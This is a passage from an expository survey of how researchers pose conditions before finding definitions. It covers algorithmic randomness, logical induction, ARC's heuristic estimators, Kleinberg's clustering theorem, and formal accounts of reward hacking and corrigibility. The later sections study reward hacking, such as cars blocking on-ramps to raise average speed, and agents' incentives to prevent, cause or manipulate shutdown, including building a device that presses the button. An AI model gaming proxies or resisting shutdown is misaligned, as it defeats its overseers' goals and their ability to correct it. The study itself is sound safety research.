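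A definition based on betting picks out the same sequences. A gambler who starts with one coin and makes fair bets can reach 2ᵐ coins on at most one in every 2ᵐ sequences, so "reject if the gambler reaches 2ᵐ coins" is a test at that level. In the 1970s, Claus-Peter Schnorr, Leonid Levin and others worked out how the definitions based on tests, complexity and betting are related.

*An operational characterization of the notion of probability by algorithmic randomness* (2016) treats the agreement between natural definitions as a reason to call Martin-Löf's concept robust. This is good evidence, because if the concept had depended on some peculiarity of statistical tests, we would not expect definitions based on betting or program length to give the same concept. The evidence would be stronger if the definitions were fully independent, but people adjusted the measure of complexity partly to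 describe random sequences. Definitions of deception are far from this kind of agreement, since those based on payoffs, function and accuracy still disagree about whether a single firefly is deceptive.

Schnorr doubted that Martin-Löf's definition captured the right concept. To define the same sequences by betting, we have to allow gamblers whose money a program can only approximate from below, with no way to tell how close the approximation is. Such a gambler may be unable to compute the next bet, which seems to conflict with Church's reason for considering only computable rules. In *A Unified Approach to the Definition of Random Sequences*, Schnorr therefore argued for a more restricted class of tests. One version requires that we can compute the exact probability that the test will reject. More sequences count as random under this definition because it allows fewer tests.

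Sam Buss and Mia Minnes gave a partial reply in 2013 by showing that computable betting strategies do pick out Martin-Löf's sequences if the gambler may also make random choices. This makes Martin-Löf's definition look less artificial, though someone who shares Schnorr's worry may not want to use randomness to define randomness.

According to *Randomness* (2015), researchers on the foundations of randomness consider the problem of defining it solved. The Martin-Löf–Chaitin thesis is that Martin-Löf's definition captures the intuitive concept. Nobody can prove this, just as nobody can prove that Turing's machines capture the intuitive concept of calculation. But the case for Turing's definition is stronger, because the serious attempts to define what can be calculated all led to the same functions. Definitions of randomness, by contrast, form a hierarchy, with some stricter than Martin-Löf's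 and some more lenient. Martin-Löf's definition and Schnorr's alternative each have equivalent versions in terms of tests, bets and compression, so agreement among versions alone can't decide between the two.

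## How has the theory of reasoning agents posed its open definitions?

Martin-Löf made randomness definable by allowing only tests that a program can carry out. Theorists who study idealised reasoning agents have used a similar restriction to define good reasoning about mathematics. In two research programmes, theorists in this field published conditions for a definition before they had one. They have since found a definition that meets most of the conditions in the first programme, but they are still searching for one in the second.

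### Uncertainty about arithmetic

If we ask someone whether the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, and they have no time to work it out, a sensible answer is "probably not, about 10%". Standard probability theory rules out this answer because it requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. In logic, any statement implies a true mathematical statement, so if the digit is a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is. Anyone who is certain that 1 + 1 = 2 would then have to be certain about the digit too.

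In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) trace this problem at least to the statistician I. J. Good in 1950. They note that it was never clear what would count as a solution, so researchers listed desiderata instead. *Logical Induction* collects 17 of these, many of them decades old.

According to this list, a computer should be able to run the method that produces the probabilities. The probabilities should become logically consistent in the limit and be roughly consistent before then. For example, before anyone has run a program that outputs a single number, a reasoner shouldn't give 100% to both "the output is 0" and "the output is 1", even if it would correct itself as soon as the program finished. About 30% of the statements to which the reasoner gives a probability of 30% should be true. It shouldn't be completely certain of anything without a proof, a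 requirement that goes back to Carnap. It should expect its later beliefs to be more accurate than its present ones.

Garrabrant and colleagues had doubts about one item, that a reasoner who knows something should know that she knows it. It isn't obvious how many levels of such knowledge to require.

### The Benford test

Very few of these desiderata specify what probability a particular statement should have. A year earlier, *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test* (Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2015) had proposed a case with a numerical answer that a satisfactory definition must get right.

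The case uses a sequence of numbers that grows extremely fast. The first is 27 and the second is 3²⁷, or 7,625,597,484,987. The third is a tower of 7,625,597,484,987 threes, each the exponent of the one below, and probably nobody will ever know its first digit. The problem is to say how probable it is that this digit is a 1.

Every number in the sequence is a power of 3. A number starts with 1 if it is between 1 and 2 times a power of ten, so the fractional part of its base-10 logarithm is between 0 and log₁₀ 2. The logarithms of the powers of 3 are the multiples of log₁₀ 3, and their fractional parts are spread evenly between 0 and 1. So the proportion of powers of 3 that start with 1 approaches log₁₀ 2, or about 0.30103. A method passes the Benford test if its probabilities of a leading 1 approach this number along the sequence and it produces them within a time limit much too short for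 computing the digits.

The required answer rests on Garrabrant and colleagues' assumption that no fast program can predict the first digits in this sequence better than chance. The proof covers the powers of 3 as a whole, but this sequence contains only a few of them, so an undiscovered shortcut might still predict their first digits.

A program can also pass the test by storing the number 0.30103 and printing it whenever someone asks about this sequence. That would be a trivial solution, so they generalised the test. Whenever a sequence of statements looks to every fast program like the flips of a coin that comes up "true" with probability p, the method's answers must approach p. "Looks like" has an exact meaning here. Let a program k bits long pick out some of the statements. Among the first m that it picks, the proportion of true ones must differ from p by less than

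c · k · √(log log m) / √m

for some constant c. This is quite close to von Mises's gambler, who selects tosses by a rule, except that the rule now has a time limit. Storing the answers no longer works, because the test covers infinitely many sequences.

Garrabrant and colleagues found an algorithm that passes the general test. They could not show that its probabilities converge for statements that can be neither proved nor disproved, and they left open whether any algorithm could both pass the test and become consistent in the limit.

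### One condition about traders

The 2016 definition starts from an older argument about betting. A Dutch book is a set of bets that is certain to lose money for whoever accepts it. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti defended the laws of probability by showing that people who violate them will accept Dutch books. The philosopher Ellery Eells pointed out that avoiding every Dutch book is too strict a standard for mathematics. A bookie who has worked out one digit of π can take money from anyone who hasn't, so only someone who knows every logical fact is safe. Eells and Ian Hacking called for a weaker standard.

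Garrabrant and colleagues weaken this condition by limiting the bookies. They treat a reasoner's probabilities as prices. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a probability of 40% means anyone can buy or sell a share for 40 cents. The reasoner announces new prices every day, while a slow theorem prover adds to a list of proved statements.

A trader is a sequence of trading rules, one for each day, and a program must be able to generate the rule for day n in time polynomial in n. We value a trader's shares under every assignment of "true" and "false" to statements that is consistent with what the theorem prover has proved so far. A trader exploits the reasoner if its possible gains grow without limit while its possible losses do not. A reasoner satisfies the logical induction criterion, and is called a logical inductor, if no such trader exploits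 it.

Many of the desiderata follow because a trader could get rich from any reasoner that violated them. Suppose a reasoner keeps pricing both a statement and its negation at 40 cents. Each day, a trader can buy one share of each for 80 cents. Exactly one will pay $1, so the trader gains 20 cents a day without knowing which is true. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) sketches a similar argument that each price must settle. If a price kept moving between 40 and 60 cents forever, a trader could keep buying low and selling high.

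The same reasoning roughly explains the answer to the Benford test. If the price of "the first digit is a 1" stayed at 50 cents along the sequence, a trader could sell a share in each statement and pay out on only about 30% of them, gaining about 20 cents per share on average. The trader must limit how many bets are open at once, because until the proofs arrive, all of those statements might be true.

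Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that a computable logical inductor exists. Their construction combines more and more traders into a single one and looks for prices at which the combined trader would make no trades. This works because a trader's orders must change continuously with the prices. If its orders change gradually from buying to selling, there must be a price in between at which it does neither. A trader that bought at any price below 50 cents and suddenly switched to selling at 50 would have no such price.

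They designed the algorithm to meet only two of the desiderata, that it be computable and that nobody can exploit it in practice, and ten others followed. This is good evidence for the criterion, for much the same reason that agreement between tests, bets and compression is good evidence for Martin-Löf's definition. The evidence would be stronger if they had published the list before finding the algorithm, since people who already have an answer may be more likely to remember the requirements it meets. But most of the items have earlier sources, and the list includes five that the algorithm fails or may fail.

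### What the criterion leaves open

Shannon's conditions left only the choice of unit open, but many reasoners are logical inductors. The criterion concerns only the long run, so changing a reasoner's prices on any finite number of days doesn't affect whether it qualifies. It could give every statement a probability of 50% for the first billion days and still be a logical inductor. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical", partly because they have only poor bounds on how soon its good properties appear.

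The algorithm definitely fails three of the desiderata. The logician Haim Gaifman proposed the first, that a reasoner's confidence in a statement about all numbers should approach certainty as it verifies the statement for more and more of them. No computable method whose beliefs are consistent in the limit can do this. The other two are that the method should run efficiently and that it should concentrate on the questions that matter for a decision. Someone building a reasoner would probably care more about these two than about most of the desiderata the algorithm meets.

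The result is unclear for the last two. One is that a reasoner should give sensible answers to questions such as what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false. The other is that it should be able to count old evidence in favor of a new theory. When Einstein proposed general relativity, astronomers already knew that Mercury's orbit didn't fit Newton's theory, but they still counted the orbit as strong evidence for the new theory. An ideal Bayesian would already have taken the orbit into account.

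### Estimates that follow from reasons

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, is looking for a different kind of reasoner. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) introduces it with the example of twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. A randomly chosen number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N. If we treat "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" as independent, both are true with probability about 1/(ln N)², so there should be about N/(ln N)² twin prime pairs up to N.

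This argument isn't a proof, and further arguments can overturn it. For example, the same reasoning predicts just as many pairs of primes that differ by 1, but that prediction fails because one number in each pair is even. For twin primes, the known corrections raise the estimate by only about 30%.

ARC wants reading this argument to be enough to change the estimate. For a logical inductor it would not be, though the inductor would eventually learn to trust such arguments if they kept leading to good predictions. Christiano and colleagues therefore want a *heuristic estimator*, a program that takes a mathematical quantity and a set of arguments about it, and returns a best guess based on those arguments. It would handle rough arguments much as a proof checker handles proofs.

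*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) gives the simple example of estimating the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. With no further information, the estimator should count each digit as 4.5, which gives 90. A proof that the digit from √101 is 5 should raise the estimate to 90.5. Once the estimator has a proof for every digit, it should return the true total, 78.

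### Six conditions, two of them informal

The 2022 paper sets six conditions for an estimator:

- It should estimate a constant as that constant.
- Its estimate of a sum should be the sum of its estimates, and likewise for multiples.
- If there is a proof that a quantity is at least 0, some version of that proof should keep the estimate at or above 0, whatever other arguments the estimator receives.
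- Repeating or reordering the arguments should make no difference.
- An irrelevant argument should make no difference.
- If the arguments give no reason to think that two quantities are related, the estimate of their product should be the product of their estimates.

The last two conditions are informal, because nobody has defined "irrelevant" or "no reason to think". Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator that met all six conditions, and they didn't think meeting them would guarantee that an estimator was reasonable.

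The conditions do exclude some bad estimators. One such estimator returns the midpoint between the highest and lowest values that anyone has proved possible. Suppose A and B are each either 0 or 1, and we can't prove anything else about them. This estimator gives each of the four possible combinations a probability of ½. These probabilities add up to 2, but they should add up to 1 because exactly one combination must be true.

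Christiano and colleagues also explain why they left out the attractive condition that a valid argument should never make an estimate worse. Suppose A, B and C are each either 1 or −1, and we start with an estimate of 0 for their sum. A proof that A is 1 should raise the estimate to 1. But if B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, so a valid argument has moved the estimate further from the truth. This one small example seems a convincing reason to reject the condition.

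### Test problems

The 2022 paper also describes how to test an estimator on a set of problems. Each problem consists of a quantity, an informal argument about it and the value that the argument supports. The estimator passes if someone can formalise the argument so that the estimator returns roughly that value, and still returns it when an opponent adds misleading arguments. The problems come from areas where a large revision to the value would astonish experts, so an argument for a very different value is probably spurious.

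An estimator could pass any finite set of these problems by storing the answers. Christiano and colleagues therefore proposed testing it on held-out cases, and planned to keep a large private set of such cases.

They suggest starting with logic circuits. Given a circuit that combines random bits, the estimator has to estimate how often the output is 1. In their example, two parts of the circuit share an input. Treating every part as independent gives an estimate of 30/64, but the true answer is 16/64. They present a method that improves on this by tracking how the parts are correlated, but it often returns "probabilities" below 0 or above 1, which the third condition rules out.

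Another possible requirement is easy to satisfy in uninteresting ways. Christiano and colleagues call an estimator *sound* if no true statement gets stuck at a probability of 0. An estimator that always follows the longest argument is sound, since a longer one can always come along. Any estimator that never assigns a probability of 0 without a disproof is also sound, provided that the proofs are reliable. Avoiding 0 in this way is one of the desiderata for logical uncertainty, but ARC wants to know whether there is always a *reason* to keep doubting, and an estimator that avoids 0 automatically doesn't show that there is.

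### Unpredictable errors

By 2024, Christiano and colleagues had concluded that the formal conditions were too weak, because a known algorithm for circuits satisfies the conditions on sums and proofs even though uninformative arguments change its estimates. They looked for a further condition based on the idea that an estimator shouldn't be able to predict its own errors.

Their first version is iterated estimation. Write G(Y | Π) for the estimate of Y given a set of arguments Π, and let Π′ be part of that set. Then

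G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′)

In the square-root example, an estimator that has not yet seen the proof about √101 should expect its next estimate to be 90, the same as its current one. If it expected its next estimate to be 95, its current estimate should already be 95.

An estimator could satisfy this condition trivially, by recognising questions about its own future estimate and repeating its current estimate. The condition is also hard to use in a search, because even the simplest case involves running the estimator on its own code, which nobody has written yet.

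They then tried a condition that doesn't refer to the estimator's estimates of itself. An estimator is *accurate* if its errors average zero over some collection of problems and are uncorrelated with certain simpler estimates. They tested this on the permanent of a table of numbers. To compute the permanent, we choose one entry from each row so that no two share a column, multiply the entries, and add up the products for all such choices. The row totals, the column totals and the overall total each give a rough estimate that is easy to compute, and linear regression combines the three into an accurate one.

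But the combination can give an obviously wrong answer. For a 3×3 table with a single 1 and eight 0s, the regression gives a small negative number, even though a table without negative entries can't have a negative permanent. A more natural combination for such tables, the row estimate times the column estimate divided by the overall estimate, correctly gives 0, but it isn't accurate in the required sense. Christiano and colleagues kept this estimate and gave up accuracy as a condition, partly because the choice of problems to average over also seemed arbitrary. They had no replacement that satisfied them.

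### Coincidences

The search would be pointless if some mathematical facts had no explanation at all. The mathematician Timothy Gowers proposed a no-coincidence principle, that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason. The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* states a restricted form of this principle as a precise conjecture.

The conjecture concerns circuits that reversibly scramble 3n bits. Suppose n is 10. About a million inputs end in ten zeros, and each has roughly a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros, so we would expect about 1,000 such outputs. If there are none, the circuit surely has some special structure. The conjecture is that there is a fast checker such that, for every circuit with this property, some short piece of advice makes the checker accept, but for nearly all random circuits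 no advice does. The second condition rules out a checker that accepts everything.

Hilton, a co-author of the 2024 paper, has said that ARC would abandon the conjecture if many random circuits turned out to have the property, because it would then no longer be an outrageous coincidence. Other researchers have been able to work on the conjecture because it is stated exactly. *amplifying the computational no coincidence conjecture* shows that, with one plausible extra assumption, the conjecture implies much stronger versions of itself. *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar and Aaronson, 2025) studies random neural networks as an alternative to random circuits.

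### Competing with sampling

In 2025, the Alignment Research Center adopted a narrower goal, which its paper *Competing with sampling* describes as estimating a neural network's average output at least as well as one could by trying random inputs. This would be useful for estimating the probability of rare disasters. If a disaster requires three independent failures, each with a probability of one in a million, its probability is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating that by sampling whole runs would take about 10¹⁸ runs, while estimating the probability of each failure separately would take about three million samples in total.

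ARC calls its conjecture the matching sampling principle. In the first version, every network has an explanation, not much longer than the network itself, that lets an estimator match random sampling given the same computing time. The estimator must also be "mechanistic", meaning that it works from the network's structure.

ARC recognised that the explanation could simply state the answer, so it revised the principle to require the estimator to answer a randomly chosen question about the network. The possible questions can far outnumber the answers that an explanation of that length could list, so the explanation has to contain something more general.

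ARC still has no formal definition of "mechanistic", although it has strong opinions about particular cases. Suppose an estimator starts from an argument that a network's average output is 0, and is then shown that the output is 1 on 100 of the 2ⁿ possible inputs. A mechanistic estimate should be 100/2ⁿ, because the new evidence covers only those 100 inputs, whereas an estimate based on sampling would be 1. Banning random sampling doesn't quite capture the distinction, since a program could use a fixed formula to choose random-looking inputs and generalise from them in the same way.

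The undefined word "mechanistic" matters a great deal, because ordinary sampling meets the other requirements. A summary of a talk, *Low probability estimation*, suggests that the principle could formally define mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks work inside, but it can't do so while "mechanistic" is one of its own undefined terms.

The recent results concern special cases, and the general estimator sought in the 2022 paper remains a goal. In 2025, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) found methods that are competitive with sampling for several kinds of random problem, including the permanents of random matrices. In 2026, it reported fairly general methods for problems of this type and launched a public contest to improve its estimates for simple neural networks with random weights. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* still describes the larger plan as building an estimator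 of how often a model will cause a catastrophe, then training the model until the estimate is acceptably low. In *Returning to ARC*, the returning executive director calls this plan "an ambitious bet".

### Recognising the answer

In both research programmes, researchers repeatedly found that a program could meet a condition by storing the answer or treating the test as a special case. Requiring success on more cases than anyone could list solved this for the Benford test and the matching sampling principle. Adding cases doesn't help with iterated estimation, because it already applies to every quantity and every set of arguments, and a single rule can still satisfy it.

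Logical induction also made a vague phrase exact. Under one of the old desiderata, a reasoner without relevant knowledge should judge a statement by how often similar statements are true. Garrabrant and colleagues replaced "relevant knowledge" with whatever a fast trader could profit from. ARC can't easily do the same with "no reason to think that two quantities are related", because its estimator is supposed to use only the arguments it receives. A fast program might find a connection that isn't in any of those arguments, and the estimator should still ignore it.

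A researcher who had the list of desiderata and was given the logical induction algorithm could have recognised it as a major advance. The researcher would first have needed exact versions of several desiderata, and could then have checked the proofs. The list even included the idea behind the definition, since Hacking and Eells had already asked for a weaker rule against Dutch books. But the researcher could not have learned from the list that this item would imply most of the others, or that a good answer did not have to be efficient.

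A proposed heuristic estimator would be harder to judge. The formal conditions and test problems could show it was wrong, and experts could probably agree on some violations of the informal conditions, such as an estimate that changes when someone adds an obviously useless argument. But an estimator could pass all these tests by combining arguments in an artificial way. In 2024, Christiano and colleagues still thought it plausible that one more formal condition, added to those on sums and proofs, would exclude every unreasonable estimator.

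## What if the conditions cannot all be met?

Nobody knows whether any estimator could meet all of ARC's conditions, and anyone who writes down conditions before having an answer risks making a list that nothing can meet. A list can also fail because only useless definitions meet it. The best-known example of a list that nothing meets comes from clustering.

### Kleinberg's theorem

Clustering means sorting items into groups by similarity when nobody has labelled the groups in advance. There are many methods, they often disagree, and there is no accepted definition of a cluster. Kleinberg (2002), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*, treats a method as a function that takes the distance between every pair of points and returns a division of the points into groups. It should meet three conditions:

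- *Scale invariance*: multiplying every distance by the same positive number, as when we switch from miles to kilometres, doesn't change the groups.
- *Richness*: for every way of dividing the points into groups, some set of distances produces it.
- *Consistency*: if we shrink distances within groups and stretch distances between groups, the groups stay the same.

Each condition seems reasonable, but no method meets all three. Three points, A, B and C, are enough to show why. By richness, some distances make the method keep the points separate. Suppose AB = 4, AC = 5 and BC = 6 do. Other distances must produce a different result, so suppose the method groups A with B when AB = 1, AC = 2 and BC = 3.

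Dividing the first set of distances by 10 gives 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, and by scale invariance the points are still separate. If we then stretch these distances to 1, 2 and 3, the points must stay separate by consistency, because every pair is in different groups. But we supposed that the method groups A with B at these distances. The particular numbers don't matter, because we can always shrink the first set until all its distances are smaller than those in the second.

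Kleinberg also showed that any two of the conditions are compatible. The methods below all link nearby points and group together any points connected by a chain of links. They differ only in their criterion for linking points.

| When to link points | Scale invariance | Richness | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| If they are at most 1 km apart | No | Yes | Yes |
| If they are at most half as far apart as the most distant pair | Yes | Yes | No |
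| Closest pairs first, until two groups remain | Yes | No | Yes |

The failure of consistency in the second row is the least obvious. Suppose three points lie in a straight line, 1 km apart. The outer points are 2 km apart, so the limit for linking is 1 km and the method puts all three points in one group. If we bend the line until the outer points are 1.5 km apart, keeping neighbours 1 km apart, the limit drops to 0.75 km. The method then splits the group into three single points, although the only change was that the outer points moved closer together.

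### Scoring a clustering instead of choosing one

Ackerman and Ben-David argue in *Measures of Clustering Quality* that the theorem results from the way Kleinberg expressed the idea behind consistency, and does not show that clustering is impossible to define, as some people had concluded. Tightening the groups and moving them apart should not make us less confident in them, but it might make us even more confident in some other grouping.

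Suppose six points lie on a line at 0, 1, 10, 11, 20 and 21. The natural grouping is three pairs. If we move the last pair to 1,020 and 1,021, consistency requires us to keep the three pairs, though the points now look more like a group of four and a distant group of two.

Ackerman and Ben-David therefore set conditions on quality measures, which score any proposed clustering. Their version of consistency requires only that tightening and separating a clustering's groups never worsens its score, though another clustering's score may improve more. They also limit richness to nontrivial clusterings, which excludes putting every point in its own group or all points in one group.

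One of their measures, the weakest link, is the longest step needed to connect the points within any group, divided by the shortest distance between groups. Lower scores are better. The three pairs score 1/9 both before and after the move. Combining the first four points scores 9/9 = 1 before the move and 9/1,009, or about 0.009, after it. The measure meets all the revised conditions, and the best clustering still changes from the three pairs to the one that combines the first four points, as we would expect.

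The revised conditions also allowed some silly measures, such as one that doubles the score unless two particular points share a group. Ackerman and Ben-David excluded these with a fourth condition, that the identity of the points makes no difference. They had no definition of clustering to test their conditions against, so they relied on examples, requiring the conditions to accept the measures people find natural and reject clearly absurd ones. Kleinberg's conditions do badly on this test because every natural method violates at least one of them.

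Kleinberg's theorem still holds. If we always choose the clustering with the best score, we have a clustering method again, and the six points show that it violates the original consistency condition. But the conditions conflicted partly because Kleinberg was defining a function that has to return a single grouping.

Kuroda, Dreveton and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Clustering Can Jointly Satisfy Richness, Consistency, and Scale Invariance*, change the output in another way. They consider methods that return groups within groups, so the four points near 0 can form one group that contains two pairs. They prove that versions of Kleinberg's conditions, together with the condition about identity, are then compatible. Uncountably many methods meet these conditions. All of these methods find clusters that are sufficiently well separated, but their results can otherwise differ considerably,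 so the conditions do not fully determine what a cluster is.

### Proxies that are safe but useless

Designers who use reinforcement learning can rarely write down exactly what they want, so they reward a proxy for it. Reward hacking happens when a system scores well on the proxy but badly on the true reward, as when a boat in a racing game circles to collect bonuses instead of finishing the course.

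Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Let J(π) be the average total reward of a policy π. A proxy is *hackable* relative to a set of policies if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

A proxy is *unhackable* if switching to a policy with a better proxy score can never make the true result worse. This seems a good definition of a proxy that is safe to optimise.

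In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the true reward is 1 for each clean room. A proxy that rewards only cleaning the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth more. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because ignoring the kitchen can at worst turn a real difference into a tie.

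The proxy becomes hackable if the robot may act at random. Cleaning only the attic scores 1 on both measures. Cleaning the kitchen every time and the attic nine times out of ten scores 0.9 on the proxy but 1.9 on the true reward, so the two measures rank these policies in opposite order.

Skalse and colleagues prove that the same thing always happens when the set includes every random policy. A policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation, and randomness lets us adjust those frequencies slightly in any direction. Unless two rewards rank all policies identically, or one of them is constant, some small adjustment raises one and lowers the other. So a proxy is unhackable only if it gives every policy the same score or ranks policies exactly as the true reward does. A system can't learn anything from the first kind, and a designer who could write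 the second kind would have little need for a proxy.

Considering only policies that score almost perfectly on the proxy doesn't help, because the same proof applies. Useful unhackable proxies exist for any finite set of policies in which at least two behave differently, which is why the robot's proxy worked at first. Skalse and colleagues call their own definition "arguably too strict" because it counts a proxy as hackable if some policy scores badly on the proxy and well on the true reward, even though optimisation is unlikely to find such a policy. Their example is that a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way.

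*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) keeps the definition but applies it to only two policies, a reference policy and the one that scores best on the learned proxy. The question is then whether optimising the proxy produced a policy worse than the reference, which is close to the replacement proposed a year earlier.

### Worse than where we started

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) begins with two desiderata for a definition of reward hacking. First, it should distinguish reasonable proxies from functions unrelated to the goal. Optimising the exact opposite of the true reward, for example, gives terrible results, but nobody would call that hacking a proxy. Second, it should specify how bad the result must be, since a mediocre result isn't necessarily hacking.

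They meet both by referring to a *base policy*, such as ordinary human driving. A reward counts as a proxy if it correlates with the true reward in the situations the base policy encounters. Reward hacking occurs if a policy optimised for the proxy gets less true reward than the base policy.

In a traffic simulation, a few autonomous cars try to improve traffic flow. Average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes when people drive normally. But cars optimised for average speed block the motorway's on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway moves fast while cars on the ramps wait indefinitely. The true reward falls from −2,280 to −57,380. Laidlaw and colleagues found the same pattern in four other settings, including insulin dosing and a chatbot trained on human preferences. In each, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy, but optimising the proxy made the true reward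 worse.

The definition also led to a theorem about how to prevent hacking. If r is the correlation, and we measure gains over the base policy in standard deviations, then

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √(1 − r²) · D) / r

D measures how far the new policy's behaviour differs from the base policy's, and the bound does not apply if the new policy ever does something that the base policy never does. With r = 0.6 and D = 1, a proxy gain of 0.9 guarantees a true gain of about 0.17, but a proxy gain of 0.7 does not guarantee any. Penalising D during training raised the true reward in the traffic simulation to −1,150, better than the base policy's. This is a good example of what Carnap meant by fruitfulness.

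The drawback of this definition is that what counts as hacking depends on the base policy. If human drivers already caused gridlock, cars that blocked the ramps might still do better than the human drivers, and the definition would not count this as hacking. Anyone who uses the definition has to defend their choice of base policy.

### Corrigibility

Researchers have also found conflicts among the requirements for an AI system that accepts correction. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call a system corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention, despite the usual incentives to resist. They study a simple case, an agent with a shutdown button. The programmers have a possibly flawed utility function for normal operation, U_N, and another that rewards shutting down, U_S. The problem is to combine them into a utility function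 that meets five desiderata:

1. The agent has an incentive to shut down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent this.
3. It has no incentive to press the button or get someone else to press it.
4. It builds other agents only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise, it maximises U_N.

The obvious combination uses U_S if someone presses the button and U_N if nobody does. But if shutting down yields too little utility, the agent has a reason to stop people from pressing the button. If it yields too much, the agent has a reason to misbehave so that somebody presses it.

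*Utility indifference*, an idea of Stuart Armstrong's, adds a correction to the value of shutting down so that the agent expects the same utility either way. After an action a, the correction is

f(a) = E[U_N | not pressed; a] − E[U_S | pressed; a]

The agent shuts down when someone presses the button, and it will not give up anything merely to make a press more or less likely. But until someone presses the button, it acts as if it were certain that nobody will, and this leads to two failures.

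Suppose the agent is writing software for construction machinery. Making the machines obey shutdown commands takes a little effort, which lowers U_N slightly. The correction fully compensates the agent for any harm that disobedient machines would do after a shutdown, so the agent won't make the effort. This violates desideratum 4.

Suppose the agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it just watches, it expects 5. If it first builds a device that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads, so the agent calculates a value of 10. It therefore builds the device, which violates desideratum 3. By the same reasoning, it would remove a device that presses the button on heads, which violates desideratum 2.

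Soares and colleagues also point out a tension between desiderata 4 and 5. An agent that maximises U_N exactly until someone presses the button will put no effort into keeping other agents obedient. But an agent that preserves its shutdown behaviour regardless of the resources required might waste huge amounts of them repeatedly checking that it can still shut down. The word "otherwise" in desideratum 5 leaves open how much effort the agent should make. They had neither found a solution nor proved that none exists.

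### Which desideratum to give up

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proves that no single reward function can satisfy all five desiderata across a certain class of environments if the agent simply maximises its total reward. The proof depends heavily on the assumptions that shutting down always gives a reward of 0, that some catastrophic states always give more than 0, and that the agent can rewrite its own reward to a higher constant.

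Nayebi's alternative has five utilities, for deferring to people, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task. When they conflict, each outweighs all the later ones. Nayebi proves that the agent always waits for approval in a one-round game where it can act, wait or switch itself off. A version with many rounds also covers other agents, but partly by stipulating that they inherit the same utilities.

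The agent in these theorems still maximises a single number, a weighted sum. The theorems avoid the impossibility because that sum directly rewards deference and the game leaves out the option of rewriting it. Desideratum 5 is met only in a weaker form, in which the agent does its task as well as it can after satisfying everything else.

Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, tries to preserve performance. Hudson calls a goal corrigible if protecting it from authorised changes would never alter which actions are best. To make a goal corrigible, Hudson lets the agent refuse changes without penalty. Whether or not it refuses, the agent immediately receives the reward it would have expected from its action if it had refused, plus a small bonus if it accepts.

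Suppose a robot expects 10 for going straight to a target while refusing to shut down, and 9 for a detour to disable the shutdown signal. Going straight there while *accepting* shutdown now earns 10 plus the bonus, so the robot does that. The method also seems to deal with the coin. An agent that values each action as though it would refuse to shut down expects no gain from a device that presses the button on tails, so it has no reason to build one. Soares and colleagues had suggested that this sort of counterfactual reasoning might help.

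Hudson claims to meet desiderata 1, 2, 3 and 5, and offers an extension for 4 that assumes we know which actions create incorrigible agents. The method also requires that every way of blocking a change leave the agent at least slightly worse off. Because the agent plans as if it will never shut down, it may start work that is dangerous to abandon halfway. Hudson leaves this problem to whoever chooses the original goal.

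The philosopher Elliott Thornley asks for an agent that shuts down when someone presses its shutdown button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) explains Thornley's theorem that an agent satisfying six assumptions about its preferences and choices will prevent shutdown whenever it prefers what it expects to happen if it keeps running to what it expects if it shuts down. Thornley responds by proposing to design agents that have no preferences between futures of different lengths.

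Thorstad objects that this makes the agents less useful. In tests, researchers trained such agents to choose each available run length equally often. If a short run collects 1 coin and a long run collects 100, such an agent averages 50.5 coins, while an ordinary agent gets 100. The loss has no limit, because we can make the long run as valuable as we like.

Thorstad would change the list instead. An agent whose actions would cause a catastrophe *should* perhaps encourage people to shut it down, so Thorstad drops the requirement not to cause shutdown. Thorstad also doubts one of the six assumptions, that the agent cares about tampering with the button only for its consequences. An agent that cares about human wishes would also care about the tampering itself once someone had asked it to shut down. This is a fair criticism of the theorem's scope, but it relies on the agent caring about human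 wishes, and the shutdown button was supposed to help when programmers had got the agent's goals wrong.

### What an impossibility proof is worth

An impossibility proof is much easier to check than a definition. Anyone who understands the three conditions on clustering can verify the argument about A, B and C without knowing what a cluster is. A research agent that returned such a proof would save the poser from searching endlessly for a definition that cannot exist, so the proof should count as an answer to a well-posed problem.

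Dropping any of Kleinberg's three conditions would remove the contradiction, so the proof alone doesn't settle which one to weaken. But its steps can help us decide. The proof uses consistency only when we stretch the distances between separate points, so we can ask whether stretching should always leave the groups unchanged. The example with six points suggests that it shouldn't. The proof about unhackable proxies depends on considering every small random variation in behaviour, so we might ask which policies training could plausibly find.

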